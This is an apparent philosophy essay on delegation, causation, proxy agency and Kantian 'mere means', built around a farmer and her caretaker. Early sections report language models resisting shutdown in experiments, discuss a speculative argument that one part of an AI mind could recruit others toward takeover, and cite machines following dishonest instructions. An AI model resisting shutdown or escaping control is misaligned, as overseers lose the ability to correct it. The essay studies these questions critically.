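Omohundro allows exceptions. A system might accept a changed goal if it would otherwise be shut down, since keeping part of the goal is better than losing all of it. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he mentions an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and reveals it to deter an attacker, much as Schelling's buyer showed the seller his bet.

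The argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it stops pursuing the goal only once it no longer has it.

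One critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. Not pressing it would be a mistake on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall then and pressing the button is necessary for getting one. This is convincing if Marian wants the wall to be blue, but less so if she only wants to satisfy whatever goals she has at the time. In that case, she might prefer to exchange the goal for an easier one. She would then make a poor caretaker, since she might start wanting a wet field once a hard winter made it difficult to keep the field dry.

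Gallow tests a more general version of the argument by asking what a rational agent would probably do if its desires were chosen at random. Suppose an agent will later choose between two prizes, but will certainly choose the first if it changes its desires now. If it keeps its desires, it can get whichever prize it prefers. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and getting the first prize, keeping them and getting the second, and changing them and getting the first. If the agent is equally likely to like any of these best, it will keep its desires two times out of three. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Being able to recall the caretaker leaves the farmer more choices, but recalling him may take away some of his.

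A delegate's desires can depend on the delegator's, though. If the caretaker has adopted the farmer's goal in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, he wants a dry field only for as long as she does. When she tells him to stop, he loses that reason to go on, although he may still want his wages. The problem arises if he has started to want the field dry for its own sake, because he then still has a reason to continue.

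Thorstad (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it if Thorstad tells him to. A request to stop can also give a delegate new information. If the caretaker cares about people downstream, he may infer from the farmer's alarm that draining the field is dangerous. Thorstad concludes that arguments for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown in a catastrophe need further assumptions about how little those systems would care about human preferences.

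Experiments on language models provide some evidence. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. This suggests that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance. But as Thorstad points out, nothing serious depended on the outcome, so the experiment is a poor guide to cases with serious stakes.

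Another approach is to build agents that do not care how long they operate. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about the length of the game presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could gain. A caretaker like this would be easy to dismiss, but there would be about an even chance that he let the lease on the pump run out.

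### A goal that recruits other means

The caretaker is harder to recall if he also controls the pump. The pump has no goal of its own, so it will keep draining the field for whoever controls the switch.

A similar worry concerns the parts of a single artificial mind. Such a mind might have many abilities, such as planning, programming and predicting events, that could serve almost any goal but do not push strongly towards one. If one part begins to choose actions for their effect on the distant future, it can use the other abilities, and each one it gains helps it gain the next. People who take this possibility seriously compare it to a wildfire in a forest where dry wood has built up for years. They argue that the other parts would not resist, because resisting would require pushing strongly towards a goal. A part able to notice and block every route to a takeover would also need much of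 the knowledge that makes a takeover possible.

A critic objected that this commits a fallacy of composition, or perhaps the reverse, because some parts of a mind may push towards a goal even if the mind as a whole does not. A club with no particular purpose may still have a treasurer who guards its money fiercely. The reply was that abilities tend to belong to parts that a newcomer could use separately, just as a car that moves under its own power has an engine that someone could remove. The newcomer would have to deal with the mind as a whole only if it were too tangled to have such parts.

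That reply explains how a goal could recruit the other parts, but not why none of them would stop it. A part could resist without having a goal, just as a padlock on the pump house keeps people out. But an agent that varies its means may try the window if the door is padlocked. The argument's own proponent called it far from watertight, and whether the barriers would hold depends on how much a new goal could do before it had recruited anything. The farmer could reduce her risk by keeping the key to the pump house, though the caretaker would then have to wake her whenever the river rose at night.

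## Whose act it is when one acts through another

If the farmer leaves her pump running and it floods a neighbour's cellar, she has flooded the cellar, and the pump is only how she did it. If her caretaker dislikes the neighbour and runs a hose into the cellar, most people would say that he flooded it, although she hired him and bought the hose. Neither flood would have happened without her, but the caretaker chose to cause the second one.

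A court cannot punish everyone whose actions were necessary for a harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, mention a waiter who puts a knife on a table before somebody uses it in a stabbing. The stabbing depended on the knife being there, but nobody would say the waiter caused it.

### A free act in the chain

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that a fully voluntary act normally breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and a later result. Suppose a camper drops a match in a forest. If a breeze spreads the flames, the camper has burned down the forest, because the breeze was part of the setting in which he acted. But if a stranger pours petrol on the fire when it would otherwise have gone out, the stranger has burned down the forest.

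Hart and Honoré described an act that breaks the causal chain as "free, deliberate, and informed". According to MIT OpenCourseWare, an act is not fully voluntary if the person lacks control of her muscles, does not know what she is doing or acts under duress. A pump cannot act freely, deliberately or knowingly, so it never breaks the causal chain between its user and the result.

The House of Lords relied on this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man supplied a drug to another man, who injected himself and died. The judges held that the supplier had not caused the death, because an informed adult of sound mind had chosen to inject. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, objects that an addict craving his next dose is a strange example of a free agent.

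Someone who did not cause a crime may still be guilty of it. If a woman talks her brother into burgling a house, he is the burglar, but a court can convict her as an accomplice. The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought the law needs special rules for accomplices because a free choice like the brother's breaks the chain of causation. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that her influence may also be a cause of the burglary, and that the rules only adjust what she has to answer for.

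The principle also has exceptions. A theft may count as a consequence of leaving a car unlocked where thieves are common, although the thief acted freely. When one person bribes or persuades another to do something, we say the first person induced the act, even if it was fully voluntary. Most delegation is like this. A passenger who pays a driver, for example, gives him a reason to drive.

### The nurse and the poisoned dose

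Suppose a man puts poison in a syringe, and a nurse injects it into a patient. Nobody forced her, but she did not know the syringe held poison. Criminal lawyers call her an innocent agent, and courts treat the man as the killer, almost as if he had pressed the plunger himself. He cannot be her accomplice, because she has committed no murder.

The nurse is still very different from a syringe. She chooses the vein and the moment because she wants the patient to recover, and in doing so she unknowingly serves the poisoner's goal. She might also notice that the liquid is cloudy, or decide that the patient does not need it. On the definitions used here, she is an agentive means.

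The English case of *Michael* in 1840 was similar. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where her own small child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was still guilty of murder. She had lost control of events once the nurse used her own judgement, but neither the nurse nor the child had made an informed choice to poison anyone. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, Williams defended results like this because he thought an unforeseeable twist should not excuse people who meant to do harm.

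### Threats, orders and deceit

If a robber threatens to shoot a cashier unless she empties the safe, she knows what she is doing but is not free, so the robber has taken the money. Other cases of pressure fit the principle less well. In one, a suspect held a hostage in front of him, and a police officer fired at the suspect and killed the hostage. The shot did not break the chain of causation from the suspect to the death, yet it was voluntary and careless enough to make the police liable for negligence. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds it implausible to call such a shot unfree. If judges call an act unfree whenever they want to convict the person who provoked it, the word no longer helps them decide.

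Orders are harder to classify because only some come with a threat. Hart and Honoré accepted that someone can cause another person's crime by using authority, as well as by threats or lies. They thought bribes and disinterested advice have a weaker connection to the crime. But some people under authority are much freer to refuse than others. A soldier may have seconds to obey, while an accountant whose manager wants a false figure by Friday has days to refuse. If the accountant enters the figure knowing it is false, he commits the fraud himself, and the manager shares the guilt.

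Deceit makes an act uninformed only if it leaves the person mistaken about something that matters. In *Field*, a man befriended another man, became a beneficiary of his will and secretly drugged him for months, hoping the victim would think he was losing his mind and kill himself. When this failed, he encouraged the victim to drink large amounts of whisky, and the victim died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because the victim did not know that his friend wanted him dead, and so had not made an informed decision to drink. The court compared him to a weak swimmer who swims out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

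*Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that the comparison is poor, because the swimmer is wrong about how dangerous the swim is, while the drinker knew he was drinking whisky and how strong it was. The article prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach, which compares causing someone to act to pulling a trigger. If a slight push is enough, the act mostly reflects the person's own character, but if only an enormous push would have moved him, the act belongs partly to whoever pushed. Feinberg also held that the more predictable a response is, the less likely it is to break the chain of causation. In *Field*, this shifts attention from what the victim knew about the whisky to the months of manipulation.

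The two approaches also differ over *Wallace*. A woman poured acid over a former lover as he slept, leaving him disfigured, disabled and in constant pain. He asked for euthanasia only after doctors ruled out any improvement. Doctors in Belgium, where euthanasia was legal, gave him a lethal injection. His request was deliberate and informed, so on Hart and Honoré's formula it might seem to break the chain of causation. On Feinberg's approach it does not, because only the ruin of his life made him want to die. The Court of Appeal allowed a jury to consider murder, but the jury convicted the woman only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

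Feinberg's approach fits these cases better, though it gives a jury no clear line to apply. We also cannot use it to determine whose act something is. A restaurant cook will almost certainly make what a customer orders, but the customer has not cooked it. If she orders a protected songbird, she may share the blame for its death, but the cook is still the only one who cooked it.

### Seeing to it that someone else sees to it

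A branch of logic can make the difference between the customer and the cook more exact. In the 1980s, the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced a logic for sentences of the form "a sees to it that p", written [a stit: p]. At any moment the future can unfold in several ways, called histories. By choosing an option, an agent rules out some histories but usually leaves many others open. In one common version, [a stit: p] is true when

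- p is true in every history that a's choice leaves open, and
- p is false in some history that was open before a chose.

Under the second condition, no one can see to something that would have happened anyway. The logic also assumes that agents choose independently, so whatever a does, b can still take any of b's options.

Suppose Ann asks Ben to open a door. Could it be true that Ann sees to it that Ben sees to it that the door opens?

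[Ann stit: [Ben stit: p]]

If so, Ben sees to it that the door opens in every history that Ann's choice leaves open. But her choice leaves open at least one history for each of his options, including staying in his chair, so each option must guarantee that the door opens. The door will then open whatever he does, which means that by the second condition he does not see to it, and the formula contradicts itself.

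The same reasoning applies if Ann asks now and Ben chooses a minute later, because any option he has then is one that her request left open. If we drop the second condition, the formula can be true, but only if Ben is unnecessary because the door is going to open anyway. Somebody may already have set a motor to open it, for example.

People do say things like "the manager saw to it that the cleaner locked up", and the logic offers several ways to express what they might mean. The manager may have seen to it that the cleaner could lock up, by giving him a key, or that he had a duty to, by putting it in his contract. She may also have made a rule that anyone who leaves the building unlocked automatically loses a day's pay:

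[manager stit: ([cleaner stit: the building is locked] or the cleaner loses a day's pay)]

The rule can ensure that the cleaner either locks the building or loses his pay, even though he is free to choose which. Without the rule, he could have left the building unlocked and kept his pay. A threat has this structure. Finally, she may only have made it more likely that he would lock up, say by raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, as a polite reminder might.

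None of these replacements guarantees that he locks up, but someone can be responsible for a result without guaranteeing it. The robber cannot be certain that the cashier will open the safe, but he is still to blame when she does.

### Acts that count as someone else's

Sometimes a person's free act does count as another's, because people have agreed that it will. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains this with the example of a company's spokesperson. When she reads out a statement, the company has announced something. This requires that the company has authorised her to speak for it and that the audience recognises she is speaking in that role. Ludwig compares her role to that of a king in chess, where a piece of wood is a king only because both players treat it as one.

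In Ludwig's view, the members of the company both cause the announcement and, by authorising their spokesperson, supply part of what makes it an announcement. Chess players similarly supply part of what makes their moves a game of chess by following the rules. This explains why proxies can do some things for us and not others. You can sell your house by having someone else sign the papers, because a sale depends on what people accept as a sale. But buttering bread depends on who moves the knife, so you cannot butter yours by having someone else do it.

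English often uses different verbs for the agent's part and the principal's part. The proxy signs and the owner sells, or the Senate ratifies a treaty and the United States enters into it. When the same verb covers both parts, as with "announce", we can easily overlook that the spokesperson performs only the last step.

A proxy may have a good deal of freedom. If an investor gives someone power of attorney over her savings and he buys shares in a brewery, she has bought them. She has not done so intentionally, Ludwig argues, because she intended only to have him handle her investments. She may not even know about the brewery. A company can likewise act without its members' knowledge, especially if its proxies can appoint further proxies.

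A court-appointed guardian of a child's property is not a proxy on this account, because the child never authorised him. If he sells the child's house, he has acted in the child's name, but we do not say that the child sold it.

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig's work to ask who is responsible when a proxy's act causes harm. He divides a proxy action into two events, the authorisation by the principal (the person represented) and the execution by the proxy. Both are intentional, so both parties normally share the blame. If a man sells a house with a serious defect through an estate agent, and both knew or should have known about the defect, both are to blame. Garcia-Godinez compares them to a gang that kills someone, in which every member is to blame for the whole killing, not just for a share of it. Either party can escape blame with a good excuse, such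 as ignorance that was not his own fault.

Who owes compensation is a separate question, which depends on whether the proxy acted within her authority. If a company authorises its spokesperson to make a false claim about a product's safety, the company counts as the claim's author and owes compensation to the people it harmed. If the spokesperson makes the claim against the company's instructions, she is the author and owes compensation to the company, which may still be liable if it failed to supervise her.

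Garcia-Godinez distinguishes this from cases where someone is liable for an act that remains another's. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and an owner for what her dog does, but the negligence is still the employee's, and nobody authorised the dog to act on their behalf.

In one of his examples, his account is hard on outsiders. A company lets its spokesperson discuss a new product, then forbids her to mention prices. She does not hear of the change and reveals a price. He suggests that the company may deny liability for any harm because she exceeded what she was now authorized to do. But a customer who relied on the price could not have known of the change either. Courts often hold a company to what its representative appeared authorized to say, which seems fairer, since the company could have told her about the change.

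The account also excludes crimes. Garcia-Godinez argues that nobody can authorise what he has no right to do himself, so a gangster who orders a killing does not kill by proxy. He is no less guilty, but his guilt has to come from the rules about accomplices or their moral equivalent.

### How people assign blame

Judges often appeal to common sense about causes. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychological experiments support two of Hart and Honoré's main principles, about abnormal events and human choices. If so, the principles describe how people judge causes, although those judgements might still be unfair.

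In *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, Lombrozo (2010) tested how intentions affect judgements about causes. In one story, Alice throws a juggling ball at a stereo's "on" button. Bob starts to pull out the plug, but Carol stops him by stepping on the cord, so the ball turns on the music. The music depended on both women, but only Alice's ball touched the stereo. In other versions, one or both women acted by accident.

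Sixty-four participants each read a version of this story or a similar one about ordering pens, then rated on a six-point scale how appropriate it was to say that each character caused the result. On average, the characters in Alice's position scored 5.08, those in Carol's 4.66 and those in Bob's 1.41. Alice's rating was significantly higher than Carol's when both acted by accident, but the two ratings did not reliably differ when both acted on purpose.

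Lombrozo suggests that when people see an act as aimed at a goal, they care less about physical contact, because someone with a goal could have reached it by another route. In a follow-up with 239 participants, all the characters in Alice's and Carol's positions wanted the result, but in half the stories they brought it about by a nervous slip. The averages were 4.94 for Alice's position and 4.59 for Carol's when they acted as planned, and 4.75 and 3.88 when they slipped. Wanting the result was not enough to close the gap. The difference between planned acts and slips came mostly from the story about pens, and the gap hardly changed in the story about the stereo.

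Carol only removes an obstacle, so nobody in these stories acts through anyone else. Still, the stories show that people can treat two deliberate acts as causes of the same result. But turning on music harms nobody, so the ratings are a poor guide to blame.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting people punish each other. In their main experiment, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. The dictator could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each player, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and a second player and 1 each for the two receivers. He could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

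In a variant with 132 other students, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair division with probability 0.4. The average punishments were:

| What happened | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose the unfair division | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| He delegated, and the second player was unfair | 1.31 | 3.96 |
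| He delegated, and the second player was fair | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| He left it to the die, which was unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| He left it to the die, which was fair | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Receivers mostly punished whoever had made the unfair choice, as Hart and Honoré's principle would suggest. A die cannot make a free choice, and it shielded the dictator much less than a person did. This was not because the die was riskier, since 40% of the second players who had to decide were unfair too. The average punishment for delegating was

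to a person: 0.4 × 1.31 + 0.6 × 0.24 ≈ 0.67

to the die: 0.4 × 2.98 + 0.6 × 0.56 ≈ 1.53

Dictators seem to have expected this. When receivers could punish, 56% of dictators delegated to the second player, compared with 17% when receivers could not. Dictators also earned the most by delegating, averaging 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, dictators delegated more often in later rounds, and receivers did not learn to punish them more for it.

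The punishments do not show whether the dictators deserved to escape so lightly. A dictator who left the choice to the die did the same thing whether it came up fair or unfair, but he lost over five times as many points when it was unfair. If people deserve blame only for what they choose, given what they know, receivers were punishing bad luck. One could defend blaming a dictator less for delegating to a person than to a die, because he may reasonably hope for decency from a person. That defence is weak if he delegated because he expected the second player to be greedy, and we cannot tell from the points why he delegated.

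The seven-point limit also made receivers divide their punishment, so a receiver who thought, like Garcia-Godinez, that two people can each be fully to blame could not take seven points from both.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign responsibility by how much each player raised the probability of the unfair result. Based on how players behaved in the main experiment, this probability was about 0.39 before anyone chose. A dictator who delegated raised it to 0.40, and a second player who then chose unfairly raised it to 1. The dictator's share of the increase was only about 2%, but he received about 25% of the punishment. In another variant, the dictator could not choose the unfair division himself, so delegating was his least fair option. His share in that variant was about 29%, and he received about 35% of the punishment. Bartling and Fischbacher also used receivers' beliefs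 about how others would play, and found that their measure predicted punishment better than measures based on inequality or intentions.

The measure would have an odd consequence as an account of deserved blame. If most dictators chose the unfair division outright, a dictator who delegated would lower the probability of an unfair result, so his responsibility under the measure would be zero. Yet he could have chosen the fair division, and other people's greed does not excuse him for not choosing it.

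Delegating can also change how much people take. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which players repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher describe the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. Both feelings can be mistaken at once, because someone who keeps hiring whichever agent shares least has chosen a selfish division without having to ask for one, and the agent still decides how much to give.

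Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a die-roll task in which people earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. Participants could have a machine report for them, and could instruct it by giving explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from or setting a broad goal. According to an earlier version of the work, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people asked for more cheating when they could use examples or a goal and did not have to state explicit rules. This was true whether they chose to delegate or had to, so the effect was not just due to dishonest people choosing to use machines. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, adds that machines were often more likely than humans to carry out fully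 dishonest instructions.

These results concern what people ask for, and they do not show that a vague request deserves less blame. Suppose a woman tells a machine to earn as much as possible, expecting it to report a six every time. Unless the machine can make a free and informed choice, nobody else's choice comes between her and the lie, so she is as responsible as if she had typed the number herself. If she gives the same goal to a clerk who understands what she wants, he is also to blame, but she is no less to blame. She has a better excuse if she did not expect the machine to cheat, though she may still have been careless not to check.

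## When using a person is wrong

A woman who gets a clerk to lie for her wrongs the people he lies to. If she tricked or frightened him into it, she wrongs the clerk as well. Running a pump until it burns out may waste her money or flood a neighbour, but she cannot wrong the pump, because she owes it nothing.

Most discussions of what a user owes the person she acts through start from Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, published in 1785. It requires people to use humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kleingeld (2020) explains in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* that by "humanity" Kant meant the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination. The word "merely" is essential because people use each other all the time and usually do nothing wrong. In one of Kant's examples, a customer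 uses a mason to build a house, and the mason uses the customer to earn money.

Kant did not apply the formula to everyone. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), Kleingeld writes that Kant was defending race-based slavery when he wrote the formula, on the grounds that Africans and indigenous Americans supposedly had a lesser capacity for thought and action. She thinks he probably gave up this racial hierarchy in the mid-1790s. One can reject the exclusion and keep the rest of his view, as with Aristotle's defence of slavery.

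### Using, merely using and wronging

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* says that one person uses another if she intentionally does something to or with him in order to reach her end, and intends his presence or participation to help. By this definition, a runner who enjoys the singing of a stranger she passes benefits from him but doesn't use him. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to catch a falling child doesn't use the spectator either, because the spectator is only in the way. A skipper who lays a sleeping passenger in the bottom of his boat as ballast does use her.

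Kleingeld adds that whether someone is using a person depends on how the user sees the situation. In Kleingeld's example, a woman at a music festival sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag, but it is a man who has drunk himself into a coma. She is not using a person in Kant's sense, because she thinks she is using a bag.

We can also wrong people without using them. Someone who ignores a drowning man or shows him contempt is not using him. Kant condemned both for failing to treat people as ends, not for using them merely as means.

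Three cases help to test accounts of what merely using someone involves:

- A borrower gets a loan by promising to repay it, although he knows he never will.
- A café owner hires a woman who wants the job, on fair terms that she understands.
- A man under fire pulls a bystander in front of him as a shield.

Nearly everyone would say that the borrower and the man under fire do wrong and that the café owner does not.

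### Could the other person share the end?

Kant explained the first case by saying that the lender "cannot possibly" agree to what the borrower is doing, and so cannot contain the end of the action in himself. Allen Wood took this to mean that the lender cannot share the borrower's end, so the promise bypasses the lender's capacity to decide for himself. The end here must be the immediate one, getting the money and never paying it back, because the lender may share the borrower's ultimate end, such as curing cancer.

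It is harder to say why the lender cannot share that end. Thomas Hill argues that sharing it would be a contradiction, because someone who wanted the borrower to keep the money would be making a gift, not a loan. The employee faces no such contradiction, because she can want customers to get their coffee. But neither does the bystander, who could consistently want the man behind him to survive whatever it takes, so this version does not rule out using the bystander as a shield. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about a mugger, whose victim might happen to want him to have her $100. It also questions the verdict on the borrower, because a lender might expect repayment while hoping that the borrower will cheat him and lose her good name. Some philosophers reply that nobody is really making a loan unless he wants and hopes to be repaid.

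On a second version, using a person is wrong if he could not rationally share the user's end. Kant held that whoever wills an end must also will the necessary means to it or give up the end. On this version, someone cannot share the user's end if pursuing it would defeat an end of his own that he would refuse to give up, even knowing what the user's success would bring about. The lender needs his money for the rent and the bystander wants to live, so neither can share the user's end. The employee can, so this version gives the expected verdict in all three cases.

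Ordinary competition is a problem for the view that we use people merely as means when they cannot share our ends. *Treating Others Merely as Means* (Kerstein 2009) gives the example of a tennis player who wants to win a tournament. She needs opponents to beat, and an opponent who also wants first place cannot share her end. On this view, she uses him merely as a means even if she plays fairly. The natural reply is that he entered the tournament knowing she would try to beat him, but this reply depends on his consent, not on whether he shares her end.

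Such cases are less of a problem for Wood's view than one might expect. According to Kleingeld, he thinks readers make "far too much" of Kant's words about mere means, and that nobody can derive definite duties from them.

### Could the other person refuse?

Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard ask whether the other person can consent. For O'Neill, he can consent only if he could prevent the use by refusing. The employee can do this by turning the job down. The lender cannot, because he does not know what he would be refusing, and the man under fire gives the bystander no choice.

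The case against using the bystander as a shield is weaker if the nature of the act has to make consent impossible, as Korsgaard sometimes puts it. Nobody can knowingly agree to a deception and still fall for it, but a very brave bystander could agree to be a shield. Kleingeld makes this objection with the case of a surgeon who kills a healthy man to give his organs to five patients. A radical altruist could agree to that, so the nature of the act doesn't rule out consent, and the surgeon would escape the charge even if his victim refused.

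O'Neill's test rules out what the surgeon does, but it also seems to rule out some innocent acts. A passer-by who gives CPR to a collapsed jogger does nothing wrong, even though she cannot refuse. Limiting the test to people who themselves made refusal impossible would exclude too much, because it would no longer rule out a man's sexual assault of someone whom somebody else had drugged.

Sometimes it even seems right to take away a person's chance to refuse. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) imagines that you ask him whether Grey committed a murder. Grey did, and if you found out, you could not hide your knowledge from Grey, who would then kill you too. Parfit thinks he should lie to you. You would consent to the lie if you could, and the only obstacle is the "merely technical problem" that asking you would spoil it. If you could forget particular conversations, he could ask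 for your consent first, and you could then forget that he had asked.

*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* discusses another objection, based on a case of Kerstein's in which he takes a cab to the airport, not knowing that the driver is under hypnosis and cannot refuse any request. Kerstein seems to do the driver no wrong, even though the driver cannot prevent the use. The paper replies that O'Neill and Korsgaard are asking how the user acts, not what condition the driver is in. A passenger who would look for another cab if the driver said no has left room for a refusal, even if this driver cannot give one.

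### Would the user stop if the answer were no?

Kleingeld also looks at the user, but she requires actual consent. On her account, one person uses another merely as a means if and only if

1. she uses him as a means to her own ends,
2. without, as a matter of moral principle, making this conditional on his consent,
3. where "consent" means his genuine, actual consent to this particular use for this particular end.

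The borrower fails this test because the lender agreed only to a loan, and the man under fire fails it because he did not ask. The café owner passes if, on principle, she would not use anyone's labour without their agreement.

To show why the principle matters, Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who selects people from a persecuted group for dangerous medical experiments. One of them happens to approve, because he believes the results will help humanity, but the dictator neither asked him nor cares whether he approves. She treats them all alike and for the same reasons, so it would be strange to say that she uses everyone except him merely as a means. Even if she selected only people who consented, because this amused her or saved trouble, she would still be doing as she pleased.

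This makes the verdict on the café depend on the owner. If she would chain her staff to the counter were there no police to stop her, then on Kleingeld's account she uses them merely as means, even those who love the work. Someone who thinks a willing, well-paid employee has nothing to complain about will doubt this.

Kleingeld can deal with the jogger more easily. The passer-by is trying to save the jogger's life and does not use her to achieve anything else, so he cannot be using her merely as a means. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Kleingeld adds that rescuers may presume that someone who collapses wants to live, unless they learn otherwise. She also holds that a careful researcher who accepts a consent form from a volunteer's identical twin, believing her to be the volunteer, has not used the volunteer merely as a means. But a man who believes that a woman consents to sex is not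 excused if he ought to have noticed her visible discomfort. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* claims that Kleingeld's account condemns the passenger in the hypnotised driver's cab, because the driver's agreement is not genuine. The twin case suggests that it does not, since the passenger had no reason to suspect anything.

A case from G. A. Cohen is harder to handle because it resembles the shield case. Someone with the sun in her eyes moves so that a stranger blocks the light. She uses him without his consent, so an account that requires actual consent seems to condemn her. Kleingeld could extend her presumption of consent to the stranger, since hardly anyone minds where his shadow falls, while nobody could presume that a bystander would agree to stop bullets. But we would then be deciding such cases by what people could reasonably object to, although the account was supposed to depend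 on their actual consent.

Desperate people may agree to almost anything, which raises a different question about consent. Kleingeld argues, while admitting room for debate, that a worker who takes a sweatshop job because she has no other way to live has not genuinely consented. If Kleingeld is right, deciding whether consent is genuine involves judging whether the terms and circumstances are fair.

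### Kerstein's combined test

Kerstein's 2009 account combines the two earlier tests. It holds that a user treats someone merely as a means if she can reasonably believe that he can neither consent to the use nor share her immediate end. The lender and the bystander can do neither. The tennis player cannot share his opponent's end, but he could have refused consent by staying out of the tournament. The lost traveller who followed an airline crew's minibus gave its driver no chance to refuse, but the driver could easily share her end of reaching the airport.

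Self-defence requires an exception. Suppose two muggers attack a man, and he escapes by shoving one into the other. The mugger he shoves can neither consent nor share the end, but few people would say the man has wronged him. Kerstein therefore excludes cases in which the other person cannot share the end because he is using somebody in a way that fails the test. The exception would presumably also cover a hostage who escapes by using one of her captors as a shield.

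Kerstein's condition is meant to be sufficient for using someone merely as a means, so a use that does not meet it may still be wrong. Suppose a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to go to excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and can refuse it, so his offer does not meet the condition, but many people would say he was using her merely as a means.

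In his 2013 book, Kerstein also gave up Kant's claim that merely using someone is always wrong. He held instead that there is always a strong moral reason against it, but that other reasons can outweigh it. *How to Treat Persons*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this abandons what made Kant's theory attractive, and that Kerstein's principles have become too long and complicated for anyone to live by. It suggests treating his conditions as considerations that a conscientious person should notice.

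*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* argues that there is no set of necessary and sufficient conditions for using someone merely as a means. In Kant's remark about the lender, translators render *einstimmen* as "agree", but the German word is closer to "align" or "attune". In most of the 20 other passages the paper collects, reading it as "consent" would be strained or nonsensical. The paper also points out that a servile person may consent to others using him merely as a means. On this view, consent can help explain why a particular act is wrong, but judging the act also requires knowing the circumstances, the user's intentions and local customs. This view fits the variety of cases, but it gives less guidance to someone who wants to know in advance whether an act is permissible.

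### The gangster's coffee

Parfit doubted that merely using someone always makes an act wrong, and he took the word "merely" more literally. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, he compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One does whatever gives the best data, however much pain it causes. The other uses only painless methods, although she knows they are less effective. Both use their animals, but only the first uses them merely as a means.

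In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit later proposed, roughly, that we merely use someone if we use him and also regard him as a tool, ignoring his well-being and moral claims and being prepared to treat him in whatever way suits us best. He described a gangster who buys coffee and regards the woman selling it as he would a vending machine. The gangster would rob her if it were worth the trouble, but it isn't, so he pays. Parfit concluded that the gangster treats her merely as a means but does nothing wrong in buying his coffee.

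By the same definition, people can do wrong without merely using anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a borrower who makes a false promise but would not have done so if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. The borrower cheats the lender but has some concern for him, so he doesn't regard him as a mere tool. Parfit also considered a broader principle, under which it is wrong even to come close to treating someone merely as a means. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, someone comes close if he uses a person and gives too little weight to her well-being or moral claims. This principle would condemn the borrower's false promise, but also the gangster's purchase.

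Kleingeld would say that the gangster may buy coffee and should pay for it, but should not act on the principle of doing whatever suits him. The same distinction between an act and its principle applies to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the normal price only because honesty is good for business. He does what duty requires, but on a principle he ought not to have. Kleingeld applies this to a man who roams the parks looking for unconscious people to resuscitate, solely to become famous. He may save a jogger's life, but it is impermissible for him to use her merely as a means in doing so.

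Parfit and Kleingeld agree that the gangster should pay for his coffee. They disagree about whether doing the right thing for a bad enough reason is wrong. If the coffee seller found out how he thinks, she would have reason to guard against theft but no reason to give his money back, so it seems more accurate to say that he has not wronged her yet.

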